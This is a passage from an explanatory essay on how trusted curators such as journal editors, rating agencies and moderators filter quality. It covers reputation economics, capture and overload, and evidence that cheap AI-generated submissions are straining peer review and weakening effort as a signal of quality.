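# Trusted curators as filters against synthetic content, and how they are overwhelmed or captured

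## What a curator does and why its word can be trusted

A curator is a person or institution that inspects items for an audience and selects, rates or approves them. Its stamp is the public mark of its approval, such as a publication, a rating, a badge or a listing. Economists mostly call a curator a "certifier" or "intermediary", and lawyers often call it a "gatekeeper". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) recounts that the Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat in 1848, John Moody began rating bonds in 1909, and the magazine that became Consumer Reports judged milk, soap and stockings in its first issue in 1936. Websites that pool the experiences of ordinary customers came later.

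Curators work in very different ways. A journal editor sends promising manuscripts to expert referees and publishes some of them. A bond-rating agency such as Moody's studies a borrower's finances and grades how likely it is to repay investors, with AAA as the highest grade. A review site such as TripAdvisor relies on travellers for most of the inspecting; it collects their scores, tries to remove the fake ones and ranks hotels by the result. A volunteer forum moderator reads members' posts and deletes those that break the rules, so leaving a post up is a weak endorsement of it.

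Curators also differ in power. Barnett notes in *Intermediaries Revisited* that scholars sometimes distinguish bodies that only certify from bodies that can also shut things out of a market. Editors and moderators can keep an item off their own pages. Rating agencies and review sites give a verdict and let the audience decide what to do with it, so a hotel with very low scores can keep renting rooms.

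Synthetic content is text, images, audio, video or code that generative AI has produced wholly or largely. President Biden's executive order on AI used a wider definition, covering information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI", as quoted in the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. That definition probably includes a heavily retouched photograph. Neither definition depends on quality, and a paper can be good or bad whether a person or an AI wrote it. The problem for curators is that submissions have become easy to produce and polish while expert attention remains scarce, as Bichler and Gopal (2026) describe in *Certification under Cheap Generation*. Whether curators can keep filtering under these conditions depends on why people relied on them in the first place.

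### Why audiences leave the checking to someone else

People need a curator when they cannot judge quality for themselves. Diners can tell that a meal is bad by eating it, but the quality of what economists call credence goods remains unclear even after use. A patient who recovers badly from heart surgery often cannot tell whether the hospital was at fault, and Dranove and Jin point out that experience is of limited value for things people buy so rarely. Warranties work for televisions but are almost unheard of for hospital care.

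Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can destroy a market. To put his used-car example in dollars, suppose that cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and no buyer will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the better cars leave the market, and the average car on offer is then worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth, on average, three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nothing sells, even though buyers value the cars more than their owners do.

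Someone who could tell the cars apart, and whom buyers believed, would revive this market. Akerlof observes that such a person could earn up to the difference between what the buyer would pay and what the seller would accept. Curators in general can make money in the same way.

Buyers are better off relying on a curator than inspecting for themselves, mostly because each of them would otherwise repeat the others' work. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gives the example of a borrower who needs $1 million from 10,000 lenders with $100 each. Checking on the borrower costs $200, so if every lender checks, they spend $2 million to monitor a $1 million loan. One delegate could do the job for $200. Checking saves $200,000 in this example, because lenders who know the borrower's true position can avoid forcing a needless bankruptcy. Delegation is therefore worthwhile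 as long as keeping the delegate honest costs less than $199,800.

The savings from relying on a curator grow with its audience. Barnett reports that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, examined almost 90,000 products in 2009 and authorised its mark on 20 billion items, more than 200,000 for every product tested. No household could do its own electrical testing at a similar cost per item.

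Diamond also recognized that once lenders delegate the checking, they cannot verify that the delegate did any. An audience that relies on a curator has the same problem, because it cannot inspect the curator's checking any more than it could inspect the content. Barnett describes this in Akerlof's terms, as a lemons problem that can move from the market for goods to the market for verdicts on them. If nobody can tell careful curators from careless ones, the careless ones can copy the careful ones' stamps of approval and undercut them.

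### Reputation as a bond

The standard reason for trusting a curator with a good name is that it has something to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked this out for ordinary producers. They assumed that courts do not enforce contracts and that managers care about wealth and place no value on honesty as such. Under these assumptions, a firm is kept from selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones only by the prospect of future profit, which it forfeits when customers find out. A firm whose price barely covers its costs will therefore always cheat, since it has no future profit to forfeit. Customers must pay something over cost to make honesty worthwhile, and Klein and Leffler liken the capital that a firm sinks into its name to collateral. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*,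 derived a similar premium and added that it also repays the firm for the expense of building a reputation. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, extended the argument to certifiers, whose product is the verdict itself.

A simple version fits on one line. Let *m* be the profit per period that a curator earns because its audience trusts it. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next period, and let *d* be the chance that the audience discovers a given false verdict. Suppose that discovery ends the audience's trust for good. The curator then loses δ*m* next period, δ²*m* in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to δ*m*/(1 − δ). Honesty pays as long as the one-off gain from a false verdict, *G*, is no larger than that loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

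*G* ≤ *d* × δ × *m* / (1 − δ)

If *m* = 10 and δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 90. The curator should then turn down offers of up to 45 if the audience discovers half of all false verdicts (*d* = 0.5), but only up to 9 if it discovers one in ten (*d* = 0.1). The same limits apply to a curator that plans to cheat in every period until somebody notices, because it faces the same choice after each undetected false verdict.

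The formula can also be solved for how much a curator must earn from being trusted before the audience can rely on it. If the audience catches one false verdict in ten, a curator needs an *m* of 50 to withstand an offer of 45. In the working-paper version of the theory, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the premium needed to keep a seller honest is likewise inversely proportional to the chance that customers observe true quality. Slow discovery also lowers the offer a curator can withstand. In the example with *d* = 0.5, the limit drops from 45 to about 30 if a false verdict comes to light after five periods instead of one. This is a problem for curators of credence goods, where discovery may take years or never come.

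The argument is weaker than it looks, because each term can fail. For example, δ is low when an owner plans to sell the business soon and so cares little about next year's profits. At δ = 0.5, the limit falls from 45 to 5. Klein and Leffler show that the bond fails completely if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm will cheat on that sale, so customers won't pay extra for it. The sale before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale.

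Barnett objects that the formula assumes a disgraced curator loses everything, when audiences often have nowhere else to go. A rival needs years to build a reputation, and switching curators takes users time and money. Barnett therefore expects a dominant curator to let its standards slip as far as it can without driving users away. If a curator could keep half its business after a scandal, the limit of 45 would fall to 22.5. The threat of lawsuits can make up some of the difference. The traditional legal argument, as Laby sets it out in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, counts expected liability as well as damage to reputation.

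The value of *m* depends on what the audience will pay for a verdict, and so partly on how stamped items compare with unstamped items as a whole. Strausz finds that for honesty to be its best policy, an impatient certifier may need to charge more than even a monopolist would choose. A volunteer moderator earns nothing, so the formula, read literally, predicts that the moderator will take any bribe. That is a reason to distrust the formula here, though probably not the moderators, because the managers in Klein and Leffler's model care only about wealth, while people who give up their evenings to a forum presumably care about it. Still, something other than the bond keeps volunteers honest, and the theory can't be used to estimate how large a bribe they would refuse.

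### Overload and capture

A curator can make two kinds of error: approving a bad item (a false pass) or turning away a good one (a false rejection). Counting only one kind makes almost any curator look good. An editor who rejects everything, for example, has no false passes. Bichler and Gopal recount an experiment in which AI agents ran their own research and founded a journal. Referees who saw only the text of the papers flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. If every flag had meant rejection, the journal would have made 5 false passes and 10 false rejections, and readers could have learned almost nothing from its approval.

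Curators make such errors for different reasons, which need different remedies. Overload can cause them even when everyone involved is honest. It occurs when a curator receives more submissions than it can inspect at its usual depth. The limit is its review capacity, the amount of competent inspection it can supply in a given period. An editor with 40 hours of referee time a week, at four hours a paper, can handle ten papers. If twenty arrive, the editor can halve the time for each, let a queue build up or send half of them back unread.

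A curator is captured when its verdicts serve those it judges, or those who fund or govern it, instead of its audience. Critics have accused the rating agencies of this over the mortgage securities they approved between 2000 and 2007. Strausz models capture as a bribe, but instead of cash the client can give the curator other business, which is usually worth less to the curator than the client spends on it. A captured curator may have all the time and skill it needs, so hiring more reviewers, which helps with overload, does not reduce capture. Its mistakes tend to favour whoever has influence over it, whereas an overloaded curator's mistakes can affect anyone.

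Overload and capture can be hard to tell apart from outside, and overload can lead to capture. Suppose the earlier curator, with *m* = 10 and δ = 0.9, is offered 20 for a false pass. In a quiet market, where the audience discovers half of all false verdicts (*d* = 0.5), the limit is 45 and the curator refuses. Then easily produced submissions flood the market. Readers have far more to get through and give few items a second look, and overworked reviewers make so many honest mistakes that a bought verdict looks like another one. If *d* falls to 0.1, the limit falls to 9 and the offer of 20 is worth taking. The curator is no greedier than before, but it risks less by selling its verdict because the audience is less likely to find out.

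In Strausz's model, a captured certifier collects the bribe and also saves the cost of inspecting. That saving matters most when reviewers' time is scarcest, so a flood of submissions can raise the gain from cheating while lowering the risk. Even without a bribe, a certifier may be tempted to skip the inspection just to save time.

However, Strausz also finds that honesty becomes easier to sustain when a certifier expects more work in future, because it has more to lose. If every new submission brings a fee, a flood raises *m*, and an *m* of 50 would restore the old limit of 45 even with *d* at 0.1. But Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false verdict once they have used the product, and a flood makes that discovery less likely. A journal that charges authors nothing to submit, or a moderator who works for free, also has more to read without any increase in *m*.

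## How cheap generation raises supply and removes the signs of quality curators relied on

Editors at Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, received 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). In the first half of 2026, submissions again grew by over 20%, while the number of articles Elsevier published grew by 7%, its parent company, RELX, reported in *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). Submissions to Springer Nature, the second largest publisher, rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million in 2025, and it published 539,000 research articles, according to its press release *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026). By comparison, the number of articles published worldwide has grown by an average of 5.1% a year over the past half century, according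 to a joint study by Elsevier and Jisc (2026), which provides digital services to British universities.

Growth was slower on ScholarOne, a system many publishers use to receive manuscripts. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that ScholarOne took in 3.86 million submissions in 2025, only 7% more than in 2024, but that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. One quarter is a poor guide to a full year, however. Dahl (2026), who runs the system, puts growth in the first quarter of 2025 at 17%, so growth must have been much slower in the rest of that year for the annual figure to be only 7%.

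The figures from outside publishing are weaker. According to an industry report, LinkedIn received about 11,000 job applications a minute in July 2025, and applications had risen more than 45% in a year. The computer scientist Narayanan lists these figures in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* but warns about their source.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

A publisher's submissions can grow because authors switch from its rivals. Springer Nature's article output grew by a little more than 12% in 2025 while the world market grew by about 8%, according to the company's *Financial Results FY 2025 Conference Call* (2026). Erik Engstrom, chief executive of Elsevier's parent company, similarly thinks part of that company's growth may have come because worries about research integrity are steering authors towards well-known brands.

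Publishers' totals also count a paper again each time its authors try another journal. If authors keep submitting until a journal accepts, the average paper needs 2.5 submissions when journals accept 40% of what they receive, and 3 when they accept a third. A fall in the acceptance rate from 40% to a third would therefore raise submissions by 20% with no increase in the number of papers. Something like this is probably happening, because editors on ScholarOne now reject 2.49 manuscripts without review for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022, according to Hansen. These resubmissions still add to editors' work, since a resubmitted paper takes as long to read as a new one.

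Research is growing too. Engstrom attributes the growth to more researchers and larger research budgets as well as "productivity tools". Springer Nature's chief executive, Frank Vrancken Peeters, credits AI but also the growing output of China, India, Turkey and Latin America. Jisc found that low- and middle-income countries produced 54% of the world's articles in 2025, against 11% in 1995. But these changes have been under way for decades, so they explain steady growth better than a sudden jump to 20% or 30%. AI is the obvious candidate for much of the difference, though the publishers' totals don't separate out its effect. The same is true of arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before review. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that it received about 42,000 new papers in October 2026 despite a new cap on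 submissions.

Better evidence comes from the submission records of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and used 230 full manuscripts to check that the abstracts were reasonably representative. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, excluding December 2023 and December 2025. The surge during the COVID-19 pandemic was about half as large. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so authors already had it for a year of the earlier period, and the true rise since its release is probably larger.

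After ChatGPT's release, the journal received fewer manuscripts with little or no AI writing. Manuscripts with more AI writing offset that decline and accounted for all of the growth in submissions. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI use, not organic growth in the field, is the main cause of the rise. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it. An author who would have submitted anyway, but now has ChatGPT rewrite the abstract, moves from one group to the other without adding to the total.

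Their comparison of business schools is more persuasive. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their publications in a list of leading journals, and some schools responded by publishing much more in them. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar records before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose more at the responsive schools, and the difference was significant in every category of manuscript above 15% AI writing. We would expect this if AI made papers easier to write and the schools' incentives gave people a reason to write more of them. The measure of incentives is noisy, as the researchers admit, and schools that chase rankings may differ in other ways.

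Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, looked at individual researchers instead. From papers posted on three large preprint servers up to June 2024, they inferred when each researcher had started using a language model and estimated how output then changed. Achim reports that it rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the kind of researcher. These estimates may be too high if people tend to take up a writing tool when they have several papers to finish. But they also predate two years of rapid improvement in the tools.

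### How effort worked as a filter

Before AI, the effort of preparing a submission screened out some weak work before it reached curators. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer who cannot observe ability can still learn something about it from an action that only able candidates find worthwhile. In Spence's example, the action is getting an education, which is harder for less able people. The action need not be useful in itself, as long as weak candidates would be worse off copying it.

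A careful cover letter can work in the same way. Suppose writing one takes an hour, which the applicant values at $30, and the job is worth $500 to whoever gets it. A suitable applicant who sends a careful letter has a one-in-five chance of getting the job, so the letter is worth $100. An unsuitable applicant has a one-in-25 chance, because the interview usually reveals the poor fit, so the letter is worth $20. Only suitable applicants write, because only for them is the letter worth more than the hour it takes. If 20 of the 100 people interested in the job are suitable, the employer receives 20 letters, all from people worth interviewing.

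Now suppose that AI cuts the cost of the letter to $1. All 100 people send one, and only one letter in five comes from a suitable applicant. Unsuitable applicants would still apply even if the crowd cut everyone's chances to a fifth of what they were, because a letter would still be worth $4 to them, more than the $1 it costs. The employer has five times as much to read and can no longer infer anything from the care put into a letter. A letter is informative only if it costs more than it is worth to weak applicants and less than it is worth to strong ones, which in this example means between $20 and $100.

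Without AI, the 20 suitable applicants spent $600 worth of time on letters. With AI, all 100 applicants spend a total of $100. If reading a letter costs the employer $5, its reading cost rises from $100 to $500, while the combined cost to applicants and employer falls from $700 to $600. Cheap letters can therefore save effort overall, before counting any extra interviews, and still overwhelm the employer, who now bears most of that effort. Drafting time has fallen by a similar order of magnitude in some real cases. At one Californian cybersecurity firm, drafting a sales email took 15 minutes per prospect by hand and 45 seconds with AI, according to an example in Narayanan's collection.

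Editors and referees respond to presentation as well as to the effort behind it. In an experiment that Bichler and Gopal describe, economists rated working papers higher after professional language editing and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. Some of that may be reasonable, since a clear paper is easier to judge. But the research was the same in both versions, and such editing now costs almost nothing.

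If anyone can produce a tidy paper with one experiment, a journal could try to restore the filter by requiring five. Achim analyses this response in a mathematical model of peer review, where editors cannot see a researcher's ability but can see how ambitious a submission is. As papers become easier to produce, the editor must demand ever more ambitious work to keep weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones, and reviewers must check the extra work. Achim proves that, under the model's assumptions, the reviewer time needed to keep the two groups as far apart as before eventually exceeds any finite limit.

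In this model, making papers easier to produce would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge if the editor could observe quality directly. The harm there comes from losing information about which authors are good, so a journal that could judge quality very well could welcome the same technology. This result is theoretical and assumes that the editor always chooses the best available policy, but it suggests that counting submissions is a poor way to measure the problem.

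### What happened when writing stopped being costly

The most direct evidence on the loss of information comes from Freelancer.com, a website where clients post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data on 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs to study what happened after the site introduced a tool that drafts the letters. According to Narayanan's summary of the results, using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%, which implies a rise from about 7% to about 10.5%.

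Meanwhile, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%. (That both figures are 51% is a coincidence.) Individual applicants gained from AI, while employers learned less from the letters. Much of what some applicants gained may have been lost by others, because most jobs need only one freelancer. Employers relied more on applicants' previous work, which is harder to fake with a writing tool but which talented newcomers don't have.

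Despite the weaker correlation, employers might still have hired equally good people by relying on work histories. Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined this in *Making Talk Cheap*, also using data from Freelancer.com. They found that employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models spread, but not after. They then built a model of the market, fitted it to the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

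These hiring figures come from a simulation of an extreme case. Cui, Dias and Ye found that the link between tailoring and callbacks had roughly halved, not vanished, so the actual damage at the time was probably smaller. Two studies of one website are also a limited basis for generalising, since clients there hire strangers for short jobs and may rely on letters more than an employer who interviews every finalist. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with Spence's theory, and Achim also cites the study as evidence that employers became less able to identify the stronger workers.

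In science, sophisticated writing is becoming a misleading sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more sophisticated writing were more likely to later be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with AI help. When most papers are AI-assisted, a reader who still treats elaborate prose as a sign of good research will do worse than one who ignores it. In a more even mix, the two relationships may cancel out, making the prose useless as a guide.

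The editors of *Organization Science* do not seem to have been misled by AI prose. Among manuscripts submitted after ChatGPT's release, they rejected 70% of those with mostly AI-written abstracts before review, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI writing. They invited revisions, the usual route to publication, for 3.2% of the first group and 11.9% of the second. Manuscripts with light AI use, between 15% and 30% on Pangram's scale, did as well as those with almost none. Gartenberg and colleagues believe the editors were judging the work as a whole, and think it unlikely that they were deliberately rejecting papers for using AI.

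Heavy AI use did not make the writing easier to read. On a standard score based on word and sentence length, the average abstract in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations harder to read than five years earlier. AI-written abstracts had more jargon and abstract nouns, but less hedging and fewer passive verbs. Thus at this journal, heavily AI-written prose became a rough sign of a weak paper.

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same authors, heavy AI use no longer made a significant difference to the editors' decisions. People who wrote weaker papers were probably more likely to hand the writing to AI, which would explain the pattern better than AI making good papers worse. If so, heavy AI use is a useful sign of a weak paper only as long as those people leave the prose as the machine wrote it, and better models or a little editing could remove that sign. Gartenberg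 and colleagues also write that "the humans are getting tired," since editors had to open every one of these manuscripts to find out that it was weak.

### The case for more supply

Effort was an unfair filter because it kept out people with good ideas who wrote poorly, had little time or worked in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI lowered barriers for researchers who are not native English speakers, and these researchers had some of the largest gains in output. By making writing easier, AI could in principle prevent journals from rejecting some good papers because of their English.

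At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a pre-review rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams', after adjusting for AI use and readability. Using AI did not measurably narrow the gap. Either language was not what held these papers back, or AI was not fixing the language problems that mattered.

AI can also produce work that is good on at least some measures. In the experiment with AI research agents whose journal had trouble telling flawed drafts from corrected ones, 936 agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Bichler and Gopal report that judges who did not know which studies came from agents rated the agents' work higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour and on how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance. A flood of such work would consist largely of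 sound papers that few people need to read, and an editor cannot filter those out by checking for errors.

Books and music offer a longer record of what happens when production gets cheaper. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, studied recorded music between 2000 and 2008, when digital technology helped to triple the number of new releases. Record companies are bad at predicting which songs people will like, so some songs that would never have come out under the old system became popular. They estimated that listeners benefited nearly 20 times as much from these additional songs as from being able to buy obscure existing ones online. Similarly, Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the Gatekeepers*, found that originally self-published books came to make up roughly a tenth of the bestsellers they tracked.

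Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the number of new titles on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, as language models spread, and that the average new book had fewer readers. Yet books ranked just below the top sellers in their categories did better than books at the same ranks had before, while the top sellers did no better. The increase therefore seems to have included some additional books that people wanted, but no more great successes. The study measures quality by how much people read or buy a book, which is reasonable for a thriller but much less so for a medical guide.

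Unlike the present wave, the earlier wave of digitisation made recording and distribution cheap but still required somebody to write the song or spend a year on the novel, which kept much of the old filter in place. Listeners could also do the sorting themselves, because a few seconds of a song are often enough to decide whether to keep listening, whereas readers can't judge a medical trial that quickly.

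A larger supply of good work may not mean that more of it reaches an audience. Suppose a publisher used to receive 1,000 manuscripts a year, 10 of them excellent, and AI adds another 2,000, of which 4 are excellent. The number of excellent manuscripts rises 40%, to 14, but an editor would have to read three times as many manuscripts to find them all. An editor who can still read only 1,000, and has no outward signs of quality to choose by, would expect to find about five.

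## What happens to accuracy when submissions outrun reviewers

An overloaded editor can let authors wait or have reviewers spend less time on each paper. Waits can grow surprisingly fast. In Bichler and Gopal's model of a journal, a paper's expected time in review, *T*, is

*T* = 1 / (μ − *M*)

where μ is the number of papers that reviewers can handle per week and *M* is the number that arrive. Suppose that μ = 100. If 80 papers arrive each week, the average paper spends a twentieth of a week in review. If 99 arrive, it spends a whole week. Submissions have risen by 24%, and the wait has become twenty times longer. Papers arrive unevenly, and reviewers with little spare time never catch up after a busy week. If more than 100 papers a week keep arriving, the backlog grows without limit.

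Bichler and Gopal use this formula for its general shape and don't claim that editorial offices work this way. The formula treats all the reviewers as one person who reads one paper at a time, which makes the waits in the example far too short. But it shows why an editor might prefer less thorough reviews to a longer wait. Suppose the reviewers have 400 hours a week and spend four on each paper. If 99 papers arrive each week, they could bring the wait back down to a twentieth of a week by raising their capacity to 119 papers, which means spending about 3 hours and 22 minutes on each. Authors would notice a twentyfold increase in the wait, but probably not a 16% cut in reading time.

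Journals seem to have protected their speed. Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review Report 2025* (2025) used ScholarOne records and found that the time from submission to acceptance fell more in 2024 than in any other year since 2018, even though reviewers had become harder to find. But this measure excludes rejected papers, and editors are rejecting more papers without review. Dahl's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that such rejections rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions rose by 43%. Each of these rejections reduces *M*, but it replaces a referee's judgment with an editor's quick look.

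The smallest journals probably have the least room to adjust. According to Dahl, submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, compared with 20% at journals that had received more than 1,500. The 81% increase may be only ten papers at a small journal, but many of these journals have a part-time editor and little administrative help.

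### Why reviewers are hard to find

Journals mostly rely on unpaid reviewers, who can decline. On ScholarOne, people accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by an American standards body. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations per review secured. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, according to Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne. That is more than 18 days per review secured, though many of these waits must overlap.

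The falling acceptance rate makes the supply of reviews look worse than it is. Invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, and twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about as many reviews as before. The pool of reviewers also grew by 54%, so the average reviewer probably agrees to somewhat fewer reviews than in 2018. Silverchair also blames poor targeting, because editors rely most on the least successful ways of finding reviewers. The most successful way is to ask someone they already have a relationship with.

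The share of review invitations that led to a completed review began falling long before generative AI. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals, where it fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Reviewers' workloads can grow even when a conference recruits more reviewers. ASE, a software engineering conference, expanded its reviewing committee from 148 people in 2020 to 326 in 2025. But submissions nearly tripled, and the average load rose from 8.27 papers per member to 10.45, according to *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026).

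Extra papers strain reviewers less when they come from new authors, because new authors can also review. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation in which language models act as researchers, adding researchers left the load at about two reviews each, but letting authors resubmit rejected papers raised it to 6.64. The simulation is weak evidence about real researchers, but the arithmetic is sound, since more submissions per person require more reviews per person. AI probably resembles resubmission more than a growing field, because it lets the same people submit more papers.

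### How unreliable verdicts attract more submissions

Authors do part of a journal's filtering by not submitting papers they expect it to reject. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models how overload can undermine this. In the model, each author has a rough idea of how good their paper is. Submitting it to an elite journal places a burden *c* on the author, which includes the delay before publishing elsewhere if the journal rejects it, and acceptance is worth *v*. The author submits if the chance of acceptance is at least *c*/*v*. If *v* is five times *c*, for example, a 20% chance is enough.

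Suppose careful reviewers would let through 12% of weak papers, and authors who know their papers are weak don't submit them at those odds. If submissions then surge for some other reason, editors must either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones. Reviews become less accurate, so acceptance depends more on luck, and a weak paper's chance of acceptance rises to, say, 25%. Authors who had held back their weak papers now submit them. This adds to the load, which makes reviews even less accurate and encourages authors whose papers are weaker still to submit.

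Making papers easier to write can set off the same loop without an initial surge. Only the ratio of *v* to *c* matters in the model, so if AI halved *c*, a 10% chance of acceptance would be enough to make submitting worthwhile, and the weak papers would arrive while reviewers were still careful. But AI doesn't shorten the delay, which may be the larger part of *c* for many authors.

Under settings that Bergstrom and Gross consider reasonable, the loop makes an initial rise in submissions larger but settles before everybody submits everything. It can also prolong a temporary surge, because reviews remain unreliable for a while afterwards, which keeps long-shot submissions coming. They suggest this may be why reviewers' behaviour has been slow to recover from the COVID-19 pandemic.

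More journals mean more work for reviewers, because authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Unreliable reviews add to the load, since a rejection from an erratic journal is little evidence that a paper is weak, and its author keeps trying. Yet in Bergstrom and Gross's numerical example, having more elite journals also improved the average quality of what they published, so readers can benefit from a system that overloads reviewers. Quality rose because researchers with good papers could keep submitting after an unlucky rejection, and those with weak papers were more likely to give up at the start.

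In the version of Bergstrom and Gross's model with a single elite journal, rejecting some papers without review helps authors, readers and reviewers. They expect competing journals to reject too few papers this way, because a journal that requests a review gets all the benefit, while every journal that might have asked the same reviewer shares the loss of that person's time.

The loop depends on the assumption that busier reviewers are less accurate. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) make the same assumption in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* and conclude that even rejecting papers at random before review would make the remaining reviews more accurate, although some good papers would be lost. They support the assumption with ratings from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but a more detailed study found a different reason for the decline in accuracy there.

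### When scrutiny goes to the wrong papers

Making papers easier to produce could damage review even if the number of researchers and the reviewers' working hours stayed the same. In Achim's model, an editor guesses an author's ability from the ambition of the submission and decides how deeply reviewers examine each kind of submission. An hour of review verifies more of value when the research is strong, so an editor who could see quality would give strong work more scrutiny.

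But authors in this model want deep scrutiny, because they benefit from having their contributions verified. If ambitious papers received much more scrutiny, weaker researchers would produce papers that looked ambitious. To discourage them, the editor gives strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more. As AI makes it easier to look ambitious, the editor has to narrow the gap in scrutiny further or treat all papers alike. Beyond some point, reviewers working the same number of hours verify no more knowledge than before, and possibly less, even if the editor makes the best possible choices.

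Achim assumes that reviewers volunteer before knowing which papers they will receive, and that they give more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to contribute more to science. When the expected contribution falls, they withdraw some of their time and still less gets verified. This withdrawal makes the original loss a third larger in a version of the model where 1% more reviewer time produces 0.5% more verified knowledge and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours worked. The fall in accepted invitations fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one in which editors keep asking the same reviewers, who are tired.

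The result depends on strong assumptions. The effort needed to produce work of any given ambition must fall towards zero, while reviewing remains as slow and demanding as before. The result also assumes that authors want scrutiny, which is questionable because many would prefer a lenient referee. If weak researchers feared deep review, an editor who reviewed ambitious papers more closely would both examine the best work carefully and deter weak researchers from imitating it.

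Achim also shows that more informative preliminary screening or faster verification would reverse the decline, since each would increase both verified knowledge and the supply of reviewer time. Automated checks of code, calculations and formal proofs could help, and they are improving alongside the tools for producing papers. The decline may also stop by itself once the editor treats all submissions alike, because screening can't become any less selective after that. Society could even gain overall while less knowledge is verified, because research would cost less to produce.

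Achim presents the model as a formal version, for science, of an argument Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect human verification to become the scarce input as AI makes other work cheap. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but checking the result takes human time and experience, which limits how far the cost of checking can fall. The three also warn that there could be fewer people able to check, because companies are automating the junior work through which people become experts.

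Achim's results support only part of this argument. When the editor can observe quality, cheaper production does no harm, even though reviewer time is just as scarce.

Editors and readers who cannot observe a paper's quality may judge it by its author's name. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked, and who know only how often its author tends to be right. Suppose that using a correct result gains a reader 1, using a wrong one loses 2, and checking a paper means giving up 0.2. Readers then check authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time, ignore those below this range and trust those above it. As more papers compete for the same attention, checking one means giving up more. When it means giving up 0.5, readers check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time, and when it reaches two thirds, they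 stop checking altogether.

In this model, a flood of papers hurts unknown authors and lets established ones escape scrutiny. Reputation already influences referees. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 65% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its junior co-author, 48% when it named nobody, and 23% when it named only a Nobel laureate. Conversely, if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing, readers check a wider range of authors and give unknown ones more consideration.

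### Five years of ratings at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviewers' ratings, including ratings of many rejected papers, so researchers can estimate how well it selects papers. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied the first-round ratings for the 2023 to 2027 conferences. (Reviewers rated the 2027 papers in late 2026.) The number of reviewed papers grew more than eightfold over this period.

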